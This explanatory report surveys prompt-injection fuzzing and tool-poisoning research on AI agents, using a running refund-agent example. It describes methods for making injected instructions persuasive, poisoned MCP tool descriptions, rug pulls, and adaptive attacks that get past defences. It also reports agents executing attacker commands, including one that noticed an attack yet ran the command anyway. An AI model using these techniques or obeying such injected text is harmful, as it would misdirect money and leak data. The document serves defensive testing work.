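In the third trace, the agent rereads the email before replying. This creates two new transitions, but together they add only one mutation. Suppose that in the last trace the attacker wanted a refund on a stranger's order, but the agent refunded the sender's own order instead. The attack failed, so a fuzzer that records only success or failure would treat the email like one the agent ignored. VeriGrey would create three more versions of the email because its wording led the agent to call the payment tool.

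Comparing sequences of tool names is a rough way to detect new behaviour. An honest refund and a fraudulent one can produce the same three tool names in the same order, so the oracle still has to check who received the money. The fuzzer also mutates inputs that only cause a harmless detour, such as rereading an email. The example above compares only tool names, but VeriGrey's log entries also contain arguments. If a fuzzer compared whole entries, refunds of 179 and 180 dollars would count as different behaviour, and almost every run would look new.

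VeriGrey also changes how mutations are written. Zhang and colleagues observed that models often recognise an injected request when it is unrelated to the user's task, so their mutation method, context bridging, presents the forbidden action as a necessary step in that task. The language model that writes the new version receives the forbidden action, the failed text, the resulting tool calls and a guess at the user's request. It uses the tool calls to help work out what went wrong. If the agent never departed from the user's task, the connection was unconvincing. If the agent tried the forbidden action and failed, the text needed more detailed instructions.

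This method depends on guessing the user's task correctly. That would be easy with the refund agent, which does little except answer customers, and probably harder with a general assistant.

### How well VeriGrey worked

Zhang and colleagues ran VeriGrey on all 97 of AgentDojo's user tasks. Each user task had its own campaign of up to 100 agent runs, in which the fuzzer tried to get the agent to carry out an average of 8.7 injection tasks. They measured the share of injection tasks that the agent carried out at least once during the campaign. This share shows how many kinds of harm the search could produce, but it is a poor guide to the chance that any single attack will work. To compare VeriGrey with a simpler fuzzer, they ran both on three models, for a total of 582 campaigns.

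| Model | Simpler fuzzer | VeriGrey | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 |

The paper's abstract describes the GPT-4.1 result as "33% additional efficacy", but the gain is 33 percentage points, a relative increase of about 88%. The comparison doesn't show that VeriGrey beats AgentVigil, because AgentVigil's code wasn't public and the researchers compared VeriGrey with their own fuzzer inspired by it. That fuzzer put every mutated prompt in the pool and mutated each seed once, which is much cruder than AgentVigil's scoring and selection.

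The differences between models are also hard to interpret, because each model both wrote the attacks and ran the agent under attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have been harder to hijack, or it may have been worse at writing attacks. All three models date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents, though the comparison between search methods is more likely to still hold.

Using GPT-4.1, Zhang and colleagues switched off one part of VeriGrey at a time to see which mattered most. The success rate fell from 70.7% to 59.6% without tool-call feedback, and to 44.0% without context bridging. (The paper gives the second drop as 25.8 points, but its figures differ by 26.7.) Writing a more plausible attack therefore helped more than choosing seeds well. Feedback helped most on hard injection tasks, which often take many steps. Removing it halved the success rate on those, from 43.3%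 to 21.6%, but lowered it by only nine or ten points on easy and medium ones.

They then tested four defences on a random third of the tasks, again with GPT-4.1. The last column of the table shows how many user tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Defence | Simpler fuzzer | VeriGrey | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 69.7% | 85.0% |
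| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 17.4% | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| Mark tool output as data | 36.4% | 67.6% | 81.0% |
| Stop when a classifier detects an injection | 5.2% | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| Choose the permitted tools in advance | 12.8% | 17.4% | 81.7% |

Repeating the user's request made almost no difference against VeriGrey, though a team that used only the simpler fuzzer would conclude that it more than halves the risk. The classifier stopped many attacks but also prevented the agent from finishing a large share of its ordinary work. Choosing the tools in advance gave the best balance between stopping attacks and letting the agent work in these tests.

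VeriGrey and the simpler fuzzer were also tested on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, with ten injection tasks. VeriGrey achieved nine and the simpler fuzzer six. One task was to steal login keys stored outside the project folder. VeriGrey twice got the agent to try this, and both attempts failed. Each used a new shell command, however, and a later attempt worked. A signal that records only success or failure misses this kind of gradual progress.

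The same experiment suggests that results can vary considerably between campaigns. After the researchers restricted the agent's tools in advance, the simpler fuzzer achieved a task that it had failed without the restriction. Removing tools is unlikely to have made the attack easier, so the success was more plausibly due to chance. A small difference between two builds, each tested in one campaign, may also be due to chance.

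The study used its most recent models to test the OpenClaw personal assistant. From 74 skills that security scanners had flagged, the researchers chose ten whose malicious behaviour would show up in a trace. Only one of the ten original skills worked against each of the three models. With up to 20 runs of the agent per skill, VeriGrey found working variants of all ten skills on Kimi-K2.5, nine on Claude Opus 4.6 and eight on GPT-5.2.

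Some of that increase may come from more attempts, since the paper doesn't say how often the original skills were run. The successful variants still show what a fixed set of malicious skills can miss. Some presented the harmful step as a routine part of installation or added an invented example of its use. In another case, the changed description encouraged the agent to work without supervision. The agent noted that the description was probably an attack but still ran the attacker's command.

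### Measuring the distance to a known failure

VeriGrey favours new behaviour, whether or not it leads towards harm. Li and colleagues instead measure how close each run came to breaking a particular rule, and their fuzzer sends only requests that a legitimate user might make. They turn each run's trace into a graph of events and label each event, for instance as changing something, handling sensitive data or asking for confirmation. They express the rule as a forbidden path through the graph. If the shop required an employee to confirm every refund, the forbidden path would run from the email to `issue_refund` without passing through a confirmation.

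An ordinary program can search the graph for this path, so no language model has to judge the final result. The program also gives partial credit to runs that come close, and the fuzzer uses that credit to decide which kinds of mutation to try for which rules. It does this with Thompson sampling. It keeps an estimate of how well each combination of mutation and rule works, draws a random value from each estimate and uses the combination with the highest value. Combinations with little data have wide estimates, so they sometimes produce a high value and get another try. The fuzzer also runs each input several times because results vary between runs.

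Removing the language-model mutations reduced discoveries by about 53%, removing the sampling method by about 35%, and removing the partial credit by about 29%. As with VeriGrey, the quality of the mutations mattered most, but feedback also made a substantial difference.

Partial credit is useful only for rules that somebody has written down. Rewarding new tool sequences can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to forbid, although a person may then have to decide whether it is a problem. A fuzzer could use both signals together on the refund agent, since they come from the same trace.

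### Keeping the meaning or changing one fact

All these searches look for forbidden actions. A fuzzer can also test whether an agent responds correctly to a small change in its input. Testers need mutations that alter a relevant fact as well as paraphrases, because an agent that never changes its behaviour would pass every paraphrase test.

U-Fuzz, the fuzzer in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (September 2026), uses both kinds of mutation and applies them to either the question or the agent's stored memory. Suppose the refund agent's memory contains a note that Ana prefers store credit, and an employee asks how Ana wants her refund. U-Fuzz's six kinds of change would look like this.

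| Change | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | "How does Ana like to get her money back?" | Store credit |
| Ask about another stored fact | Ask about Ben, whose note mentions a bank transfer | Bank transfer |
| Ask about something not stored | Ask about Carl, who has no note | The agent says it doesn't know |
| Update the memory | Ana now prefers a bank transfer | Bank transfer |
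| Delete the memory | Remove Ana's note | The agent says it doesn't know |
| Change an unrelated memory | Edit Ben's note | Store credit |

Every test needs a correct answer known in advance, so a careless mutation can produce a false failure. If a paraphrase accidentally refers to a different order, for example, a correct reply will look wrong. U-Fuzz therefore sets the target of each change beforehand. A language model may help with the wording, but it does not choose the target or approve the result. U-Fuzz also lists every available combination of seed, change and target, and tries to test each one before making extra variants.

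Repeated rewording carries a similar risk, because small shifts in meaning can accumulate. *EMBERS* (2026), a fuzzer for agents that research a question and write a report, is less likely to select a seed the more mutations separate it from the original. Each selection also lowers a seed's chance of being selected again, so the search doesn't keep returning to the same one.

U-Fuzz steers its search toward runs that retrieve new memory entries, retrieve familiar entries in a new combination, or rank entries very differently when the input is only reworded. It does not use its failure verdicts to guide the search, which probably helps it avoid producing more variants of a failure it has already found.

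Memory coverage alone was a poor guide to finding failures. On a benchmark of long conversations, the researchers gave each fuzzer 8,000 runs against the Graphiti memory system. Averaged over three trials, a fuzzer that searched only for new memory entries reached 47% of them and found about 30 distinct failures, while U-Fuzz reached 46% and found 62. U-Fuzz also found the most failures in the other seven combinations of benchmark and memory system. Retrieving an entry once shows that the agent can reach it, but not that the agent will use it correctly after the question or the memory changes.

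The two groups of changes complemented each other. Changing the memory found more failures on Graphiti, while changing the question found more on another system, Mem0. Changing the question found failures quickly but stopped finding new ones sooner.

U-Fuzz counts a failure if an outdated entry ranks above the current one, even when the agent's final answer is right, so some of these failures are mild. In a separate test with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the fuzzer had access only to the agent's answers. It still found more failures than two simpler methods, but it could no longer distinguish between the agent retrieving the wrong memory and misusing the right one.

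### How much of the agent has the search covered?

When a fuzzer stops finding failures, either few remain or it has been searching in the wrong places. Coverage measures help testers tell which is true. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) finds that there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs and that teams rely on their own judgement on each project.

The simplest measure is tool coverage, the share of available tools that the tests have called. *AgentAssay* (2026) includes it as one of five measures, but warns that a single trivial call counts as much as many varied ones. One honest refund could use all four of the refund agent's tools and reach 100% coverage without testing the 200-dollar limit. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) adds more detail by mapping the connections between agents and tools. It separately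 counts the tools an agent may use, the tools it may not use and the agents it may delegate work to.

Coverage can also be measured against written rules. *Skill Coverage* (2026) describes each rule by the situation in which it applies and the behaviour it requires, then checks whether a trace contains that situation. If a rule requires a supervisor for refunds above 200 dollars, a thousand requests for 180 dollars would leave it untested. A language model does the checking, but only after the researchers have compared its labels with those of human annotators.

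Tests also need to cover the harness code, particularly where it reacts to the model's output, such as the refund agent's check that rejects a refund above the limit. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined how well developers' existing tests cover such decision points. The tests exercised every possible outcome in only 63 of the 165 decision points that handled tool actions. Coverage was even lower, about 18%, for decisions that depended on text the model had generated. A suite may well test that the refund agent accepts a valid refund but not that the harness blocks an invalid one.

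Another approach is to map how users might behave. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models in assigned roles, such as tutor or financial adviser, kept to their instructions under pressure from ordinary users. Its grid has 64 cells, each combining one of four things a user might want, one of four ways of conducting the conversation and one of four rules the model should follow. For the refund agent, one cell might contain a customer who makes friendly conversation while asking how to get a refund above the limit.

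A planning program looks for cells with few tests and creates a suitable customer for each. One language model plays the customer, and another checks that the messages remain plausible. The simulated customer is not given the test scores, so it cannot use them to adjust its messages as an attacker would.

RoleFUZZER covered at least 89% of the grid in all 15 campaigns of 240 conversations. When Ghate and colleagues asked a language model to invent difficult users without the grid, coverage was between 39% and 69%. Part of that difference is expected, because only the full version was designed to fill the grid. Using the grid also led to 26% more types of failure when the researchers grouped the failures by similarity, which is better evidence that it helped. Choosing cells at random also covered most of the grid, but more slowly. In the campaigns where it passed 90%, it took an average of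 193 conversations to do so, compared with 116 for the full method. Only one of the five roles was an agent that operated software, so the evidence is strongest for conversation.

A fuzzer with high coverage still finds few bugs if its oracle cannot recognise them. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) fuzzed 16 open-source multi-agent systems. It covered 91.1% of the behaviours it had listed for individual agents and 96.9% of those for interactions between agents, compared with 90.1% and 87.4% for the best competing method. But it found 56 previously unknown failures specific to multi-agent systems, while the competing methods found only between two and six crashes. Most of that difference probably came from the oracle, since FLARE compared each run with a description of what the agents were supposed to do. One failure was in a video-making system that finished its video but could not stop,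 because its settings did not allow the same agent to speak twice in a row.

FLARE's coverage percentages depend on a list of possible behaviours that a language model drew up from the source code. If the model left a behaviour off the list, failing to test it would not lower those percentages.

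## How are tools poisoned in a test, and how do agents respond?

A tester can alter a tool instead of the customer's email. Suppose the shop gives its refund agent a fifth tool, `track_parcel`, which a courier company runs on its own MCP server. Testers run a replica of that server in staging, so they can imitate a dishonest courier in any of the following ways.

| Intervention | What the tester alters | What stays fixed | What the trace shows if it works |
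|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading description | Adds a false rule about refunds to the description of `track_parcel` | The tool's code and results | A refund nobody asked for, perhaps without any call to `track_parcel` |
| Instructions in the output | Adds an instruction to refund another order after the delivery status | The description and the status itself | A call to `track_parcel`, then an unrelated refund |
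| False data in the output | Reports a delivered parcel as lost | The description and the format of the result | A refund that would be correct if the parcel were lost |
| Change after approval | Changes the description or output after several honest sessions | Everything before the change | Normal work at first, then a harmful call, with no new request for approval |

Each poisoned run needs a matching clean run. *PIPES* (2026), a study of manipulated tool responses, matches them strictly. The attacker controls one component of one response, while the rest of the response, the earlier turns, the tool definitions and the agent's instructions stay fixed. Testers also need to reset the records before each run. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark with 25 tools, hides the reset commands from the agent.

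It also helps to test each poisoned location separately before combining them. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) splits the tasks in its simulated law office almost evenly among attacks in documents, in tool descriptions and in both. The poisoned descriptions belong to legitimate tools that still work normally. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (Ahmed and Abbas, 2026) similarly matched clean and poisoned descriptions, though an audit later showed that its grader had mislabelled some authorised actions as attacks.

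### Descriptions that the agent reads before any call

Wang, Gao and colleagues tested poisoned tool descriptions on a large scale in *MCPTox* (August 2025). They took 353 real tools from 45 public MCP servers and placed an invented tool with a poisoned description beside them. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, although its breakdown by attack type adds up to 1,497.

For each test case, a language model first wrote an ordinary user request that called for a particular tool. A model then wrote the poisoned description, using a few examples and the server's full list of tools. A legitimate tool on the server had to be able to carry out the harmful action, so the poisoned tool never had to run. The researchers checked each case by hand, partly to remove attacks that relied on arguments the real tools did not have.

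The attacks took three forms. In the first, the poisoned tool imitated a common function, such as telling the time, and a request for that function triggered the harmful action. These attacks succeeded 36.7% of the time on average. In the second, the tool was presented as a background check required before, say, any file operation, and these attacks succeeded 26.7% of the time. The third form was the most successful, at 46.7%. The agent made the call the user wanted, but the attack changed one of its arguments. For the refund agent, that would mean a legitimate refund paid into the wrong account, and a trace that recorded only tool names would not show the error.

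The table shows average success rates for all 16 models. The researchers ran the four Qwen3 models with reasoning mode both on and off, so the paper reports 20 "agents".

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | – | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 70.9% |
| Phi-4 | – | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.8% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 59.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.5% | – |
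| Qwen3 235B | 17.2% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 34.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.6% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.9% | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.5% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.1% | – |
| Mistral | 8.3% | – |

These models are all from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The rates also measure what the agent requested, and a permission check or a confirmation dialog might have stopped some of those calls.

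Agents almost never refused openly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at below 3%. When an attack failed, the agent had usually ignored the poisoned description, but in 18.9% of failures it called the poisoned tool itself. MCPTox scores this as a failed attack because calling an unknown tool is less stealthy than misusing a trusted one. The shop might still consider the attack successful, since the call would send customer data to the courier's server.

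Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. The best evidence is the Qwen3 comparison, in which switching on reasoning raised the attack's success rate by at least 22 percentage points for every model. The evidence on size is weaker. With reasoning on, the 14B model was the most resistant of the four, the 32B model was the least, and the much larger 235B model was in between. Comparisons across companies fit the conclusion even less well, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted far better than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Some weak models probably scored well because they could not carry out the attack, as happened in AgentDojo.

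The wording of the malicious instruction had a small effect on average but a large effect on some models. Marking the instruction as important raised the average success rate by 2 percentage points. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it cut the success rate of argument-changing attacks from 47.7% to 6.4%, while a command to disregard earlier instructions raised it to 53.7%. A tester who only marked the instruction as important would have concluded that this model resists nearly all such attacks.

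### Why attacks written for outputs fail in descriptions

Testers who already have a collection of attacks for tool outputs may need to write new ones for tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues pasted attacks from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark of injections in tool outputs, into descriptions. On Qwen3 8B with reasoning, the pasted attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written as descriptions. Without reasoning, the figures were 0.0% and 14.0%.

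The researchers offer two explanations. First, a tool's output is usually the newest text in the model's context when the model chooses its next step, so an instruction there stands out more than one in a description, which sits near the start among many others. Second, the pasted attacks contained only a harmful action. According to MCPTox, an effective poisoned description also needs a trigger, which specifies when to act, and a plausible reason for acting. Without a trigger, nothing connects the instruction to the user's latest request.

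The experiment moved the attacks without adapting their text, so it can't show how much each explanation contributes. Rerunning the pasted attacks with a trigger and a reason added would help. The comparison also used only one small model. Still, it seems that an agent can be easy to mislead through tool descriptions even when attacks written for tool outputs almost never succeed when pasted into them.

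### Descriptions that sway the choice of tool

A malicious tool's description can also lead an agent to call that tool instead of the one it should have used. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MCPXKIT*, a toolkit covering 31 attacks, tested three such attacks against existing harmless tools. The first described the original tool as out of date and directed the agent to a replacement. The second described the malicious tool as the best available. The third, shadowing, used one tool's description to change how the agent used another. They ran each case ten times and counted a success if the agent used the malicious tool or produced the result the attacker intended.

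| Target tool | Original "out of date" | Malicious tool praised | Shadowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Fetching web pages | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Searching for servers | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | Not reported |
| Running a chosen tool | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | Not reported |

Ten runs are enough to show that an attack can work, but too few to rank the attacks. If an attack succeeds in eight of ten runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Across all four tools, claiming that the original was out of date worked in 35 of 40 runs and praise worked in 29, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper doesn't name the model, so readers can't tell which model versions the figures apply to.

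It also gives no baseline. If two tools do the same job and have equally plain descriptions, an agent might pick the malicious one half the time, in which case the 5 out of 10 for praise in the last row would mean that praise had no effect. To test the refund agent, the shop could first offer it two copies of `lookup_order` with neutral descriptions, swap their order in the list between runs, and count how often it picks each. Testers would then add the claim that one copy is out of date.

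Guo and colleagues also examined what the user sees. In their setup, reading and creating files needed no confirmation, while deleting files and running code did. One poisoned description, for a share-price lookup tool, led the agent to copy a configuration file before returning the price. Testers should therefore record confirmation requests in the trace along with the tool calls, so that they can distinguish harmful calls that a person had a fair chance to stop from those that nobody saw.

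### Attacks at several stages

Newer benchmarks test agents at every stage of tool use, from choosing a tool to calling it and handling the result. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines 12 types of attack across these stages and runs them with real tools. It has 65 tasks, 405 tools and 2,000 attack instances. The highest attack success rate in its tests was 75.83%.

A poisoned tool can request information it does not need, an attack that is easy to overlook. For example, `track_parcel` might list the customer's card number as a required argument. The agent would leak the number just by supplying the required arguments, so the trace would show an otherwise normal call with one extra argument. The tool's output can also mislead the agent. It might imitate a message from the user, report a false error that supposedly only a harmful action can fix, or direct the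 agent to a second tool that does the damage.

*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 types of attack in 245 cases, also built on real MCP servers. It tested 13 models, all from 2025 except GPT-4o, and checked the user's task and the attacker's goal separately, as AgentDojo does. Overall attack success rates ranged from 29.8% for Qwen3 235B to 48.2% for o4-mini. The results by type allow a rough comparison of the interventions. The case counts below are inferred from the published percentages.

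| Intervention | Cases | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Range over 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description redirects calls to another tool | 11 | 45% | 55% | 64% | 45–91% |
| Description contains system commands | 31 | 32% | 3% | 23% | 3–84% |
| Output contains instructions | 14 | 29% | 43% | 50% | 29–57% |
| Results altered before the agent reads them | 8 | 63% | 63% | 63% | 50–75% |
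| Tool changes after approval | 7 | 29% | 57% | 57% | 29–57% |

With so few cases, most differences within a row mean little. For example, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 differ by only two cases on tools that change after approval. The row on system commands is more reliable, with rates from 3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 to 84% for o4-mini. A single figure for "poisoned descriptions" would hide that spread and the much higher success of redirection. In the row on altered results, the attacker interferes with messages inside the harness, which is more access than a dishonest courier would have, but the model still receives false data that looks like a normal result.

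As a control, the benchmark's researchers rewrote the descriptions of harmless code-repository tools to sound dangerous. Four models, including GPT-5, kept using the tools, though GPT-5 and Grok 4 made new repositories private as a precaution. The agents seldom refused these harmless tools, so they were not over-cautious, but the result also suggests that alarming descriptions do little to stop them.

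Adding a general safety prompt reduced the overall attack success rate from 39.9% to 38.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The success rate fell by about 22 points for attacks that ran malicious code, but rose by 7 to 9 points for attacks that used persuasive wording or similar names to get the agent to call a tool. One possible reason is that the prompt listed signs of danger such as deleted files and stolen passwords, none of which appear when an agent chooses the wrong one of two similar tools.

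MCP-SafetyBench also reports that models which completed more user tasks tended to resist fewer attacks, with a correlation of −0.57. MCP Security Bench likewise found stronger models more vulnerable. But no model in MCP-SafetyBench completed more than about 21% of the user tasks while under attack, so the comparison is between agents that all performed poorly. *MCPSecBench* (2025), a separate benchmark despite the similar name, found that results for attacks from the server varied considerably with the host application as well as the model.

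### False results that contain no instructions

If `track_parcel` reports a delivered parcel as lost, the agent may refund the customer while following all its instructions. There is no hostile instruction for it to recognise. The oracle therefore needs the true delivery status, which the testers know because they made up the parcel for the test.

Testers also have to decide what a sensible agent could have done. If the courier's report is the only evidence and the shop's rules allow refunds for lost parcels, an agent that issues a refund has followed its instructions, and the weakness is in a build that allows refunds based on one outside source. A better test of the agent gives it access to contradictory evidence, such as a signed delivery receipt in the order record. The trace then shows whether the agent looked at the receipt and how it handled the conflict.

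*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) measured how often 14 models accept false results from web search, a second language model and a program that runs code. On average, they adopted the false result more than a third of the time for every tool, and 68% of the time for web search. Agents often gave wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly without tools. Some questioned the false result in their written reasoning, or even stated the right answer, but adopted the false one anyway. A tester who searched traces for signs of doubt would therefore overestimate how well the agent was protected. Prompting agents to verify results made them less likely to adopt false ones from all three tools and mostly preserved accuracy when the results were correct.

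A clean run shows how much worse an agent does with a false result than with a true one, but the shop may also want to know whether a misleading tool is worse than no tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) adds a condition in which the agent receives no evidence from the tool, and finds that agents can do worse with persistently misleading results than with no evidence. For the refund agent, testers would run the same case with the status "delivered", with the status "lost" and with no status. If the agent made more wrong refunds with "lost" than with no status, the misleading tool would be worse than no tool.

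*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports over 11,000 runs with Potemkin, a test harness that sits between the agent and its tools and replaces real results with false ones. In one set of tests, agents judged factual claims using ten retrieved passages, some of them false. Across five models from 2024, the rate of wrong verdicts was 7.9% with clean passages, 40.2% with one false passage and 55.8% with three. Five false passages raised the rate by only about two more percentage points. Plain, news-style falsehoods misled agents more often than formal ones full of citations and statistics, so testers should probably write false data in the real tool's plain format.

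Another set of tests trapped agents in loops. The researchers planted fake papers that cited one another in a circle among real academic papers, and agents followed the references between them. The refund agent could get stuck in the same way if an order record pointed to a replacement order that pointed back to the first. It could waste time in this loop without believing anything false, and the trace would show repeated calls to `lookup_order`.

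The researchers then repeated both tests on five newer models, with up to 100 scenarios per model.

| Model | Wrong verdicts, half the passages false | Runs that entered a loop | Steps spent on fake papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 46.5% | 99.0% | 56.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% | 52.8% |

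The newer models were wrong less often, averaging 42.5% against 58.4% for the older group. These were models of early 2026 doing research tasks, so the figures are only a rough guide to how today's agents would handle refunds. Zhan and colleagues emphasise that loops remained common, and conclude that resisting false content does not protect an agent against them. That seems right, but counting every loop entered as a failure is harsh, since an agent may have to open a convincing fake to discover that it is fake. The share of steps spent on fake papers is more informative, and it was less than a fifth for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although both entered a loop in more than half of their runs.

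The same study shows that an agent can look safe because it rarely does its task. Llama 3 70B entered loops in only 5.6% of its runs, the best result among the older models. But it retrieved a paper and followed a reference in just 8 of 450 runs, and entered the loop in 7 of those 8. Zhan and colleagues recommend treating such an agent as untested. If the refund agent rarely calls `track_parcel`, a low rate of wrong refunds doesn't show how it handles a false delivery status.

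It is not yet clear whether better models will learn to doubt their tools. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found that agents given a specialised prediction model as a tool adopted its output wholesale, and that stronger language models did so more completely. The study used open-weight models and two public datasets, so it does not contradict the improvement in the Potemkin tests. But it suggests that developers should build in a step for checking tool results, since more capable models may not check them on their own.

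### Tools that change after approval

A rug pull is a tool that behaves well until people trust it and then turns harmful. Guo and colleagues report that their rug pull worked in 8 of 10 runs. In MCP-SafetyBench, rug pulls succeeded 29% to 57% of the time, though these rates are based on only about seven cases.

This kind of test needs at least two sessions. In the first, the shop approves `track_parcel` and the agent uses it normally. The testers then change the tool's description on the server and start a new session with the same agent version, settings and user request. If the agent has no record of the old description, the model sees only the poisoned one, and the test adds little to what an ordinary description test would show. The test is mainly a check on the harness, so the trace should show which description each session loaded, whether the harness detected the difference, and whether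 it asked a person to approve the tool again.

If the output changes mid-session, the model can compare it with the earlier, unpoisoned results still in its context. Those results might make the agent more suspicious of a sudden odd result, or more willing to trust it. Testers can find out which by varying the number of unpoisoned calls before the change and keeping everything else fixed. VeriGrey describes an attack of this type, in which a code scanner became malicious once the user relied on it.

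### What scanning and version pinning can catch

A scanner can stop some poisoned tools before the agent runs by checking their descriptions, and sometimes their code, for suspicious content. Wang and colleagues recommend scanning each tool when it is first registered and removing suspicious commands from its description. Pinning the approved version and verifying it with a checksum reveals later changes.

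| Intervention | Scan before approval | Pinned version and checksum | What a live run adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading description | Can catch it if the wording looks suspicious | Preserves the poisoned text if it was there at approval | Whether the agent follows it |
| Instructions in the output | Can catch them only if they are in the tool's code | Does not cover text fetched at run time | Whether the agent follows them and any output filter works |
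| False data in the output | Has no suspicious wording to find | Does not cover data fetched at run time | Whether the agent checks other evidence |
| Change after approval | Misses it unless the scan is repeated | Catches changes to whatever the checksum covers | Whether the harness really blocks the changed version |

Scanning descriptions is hard because honest descriptions contain commands too. "Always call `lookup_order` before `issue_refund`" is good advice, but it is phrased like an attack. The harmful commands can also be outside the description. In one demonstration by Guo and colleagues, a description only told the agent to install a project from a code-sharing site, and the dangerous commands were in that project's installation instructions. They also describe pairs of tools that look harmless separately and leak data only when an agent uses them together. A scanner that examines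 one tool at a time would miss these.

If the shop installs a tool on its own machines, a checksum can cover both the code and the description. But the courier's tool, `track_parcel`, runs on the courier's server, so the main limit of pinning it is that the shop can verify only the description it receives. The courier could start reporting delivered parcels as lost without changing the description, and every checksum would still match.

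## What do adaptive attackers find that fixed tests miss?

A fixed test runs the same collection of hostile emails and poisoned tools on every new build, however the agent responds. An adaptive attacker watches the responses and changes the attack. Suppose the refund agent receives a fake notice from head office and replies that it can't accept policy changes by email. A fixed test records a failed attack and moves on to the next message, while an adaptive attacker uses the reply to write a second email that lies about the order instead of the policy.

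Fixed tests are still worth running because they take few resources to run and expose every build to the same attacks, so a rise in the attack success rate is a clear warning. A low rate is harder to interpret. The developers may have trained the model on the same published attacks or built a filter that recognises them, and many of the attacks may have been written for models that nobody uses any more. The shop can conclude from a score of 0% only that its agent resists these particular emails.

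### Measuring the gap

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports experiments from January 2025 that gave an early measurement of how much a fixed test can miss. (The centre has since been renamed, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows, but its publications on agent hijacking use the old name.) The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known hijacking attacks much better than the previous version. In AgentDojo's office environment, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

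Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the office tasks. The strongest attack succeeded 81% of the time on other office tasks that they had held back, so that rate doesn't just reflect tuning to the quirks of a few tasks. The attacks also worked in the team-chat, travel and banking environments, although the red-teamers had developed them only in the office one. CAISI concludes that real attackers may succeed without detailed knowledge of the environment. This gives the shop a reason not to rely on keeping its tools and system prompt secret.

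Attackers can also gain by repeating an attack without changing it. In the CAISI test described earlier, repetition raised the success rate from 57% to 80%. Because the model's responses vary randomly, an email that fails once may work when sent again. A real attacker can also rewrite the email between attempts, which can improve the odds of every later attempt.

The experiment covered one model, now two years old, and CAISI doesn't say how much work the new attacks took. But in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks also got past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

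Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes fixed and adaptive tests of Beam, the company's first open-weight model. In the fixed test, a modified version of AgentDojo, every attack used the same template, a message posing as the user. Beam carried out the attacker's task in 3.1% of 949 runs. When the company added a short instruction to ignore commands in tool outputs, the rate fell to 0.3%.

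Reflection AI also hired Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, to attack Beam with Shade, an automated attacker built on language models that Gray Swan trained for the purpose. Shade makes up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Individual attempts rarely worked, but a persistent search could find a working attack in most scenarios, according to a summary that covers prompt injection and three kinds of harmful request together.

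The two tests used different scenarios and harnesses, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer who saw only the 0.3% result would probably be far too confident. Reflection AI cautions that its fixed test does not measure robustness to attackers who adapt.

### The 2025 challenge

Few companies can employ enough red-teamers to test an agent thoroughly, which is one reason to hold public contests. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that contests are especially useful for models that already resist the known attacks, because fixed tests no longer distinguish between them.

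*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that ran on Gray Swan's website from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attempted about 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models, and over 62,000 succeeded.

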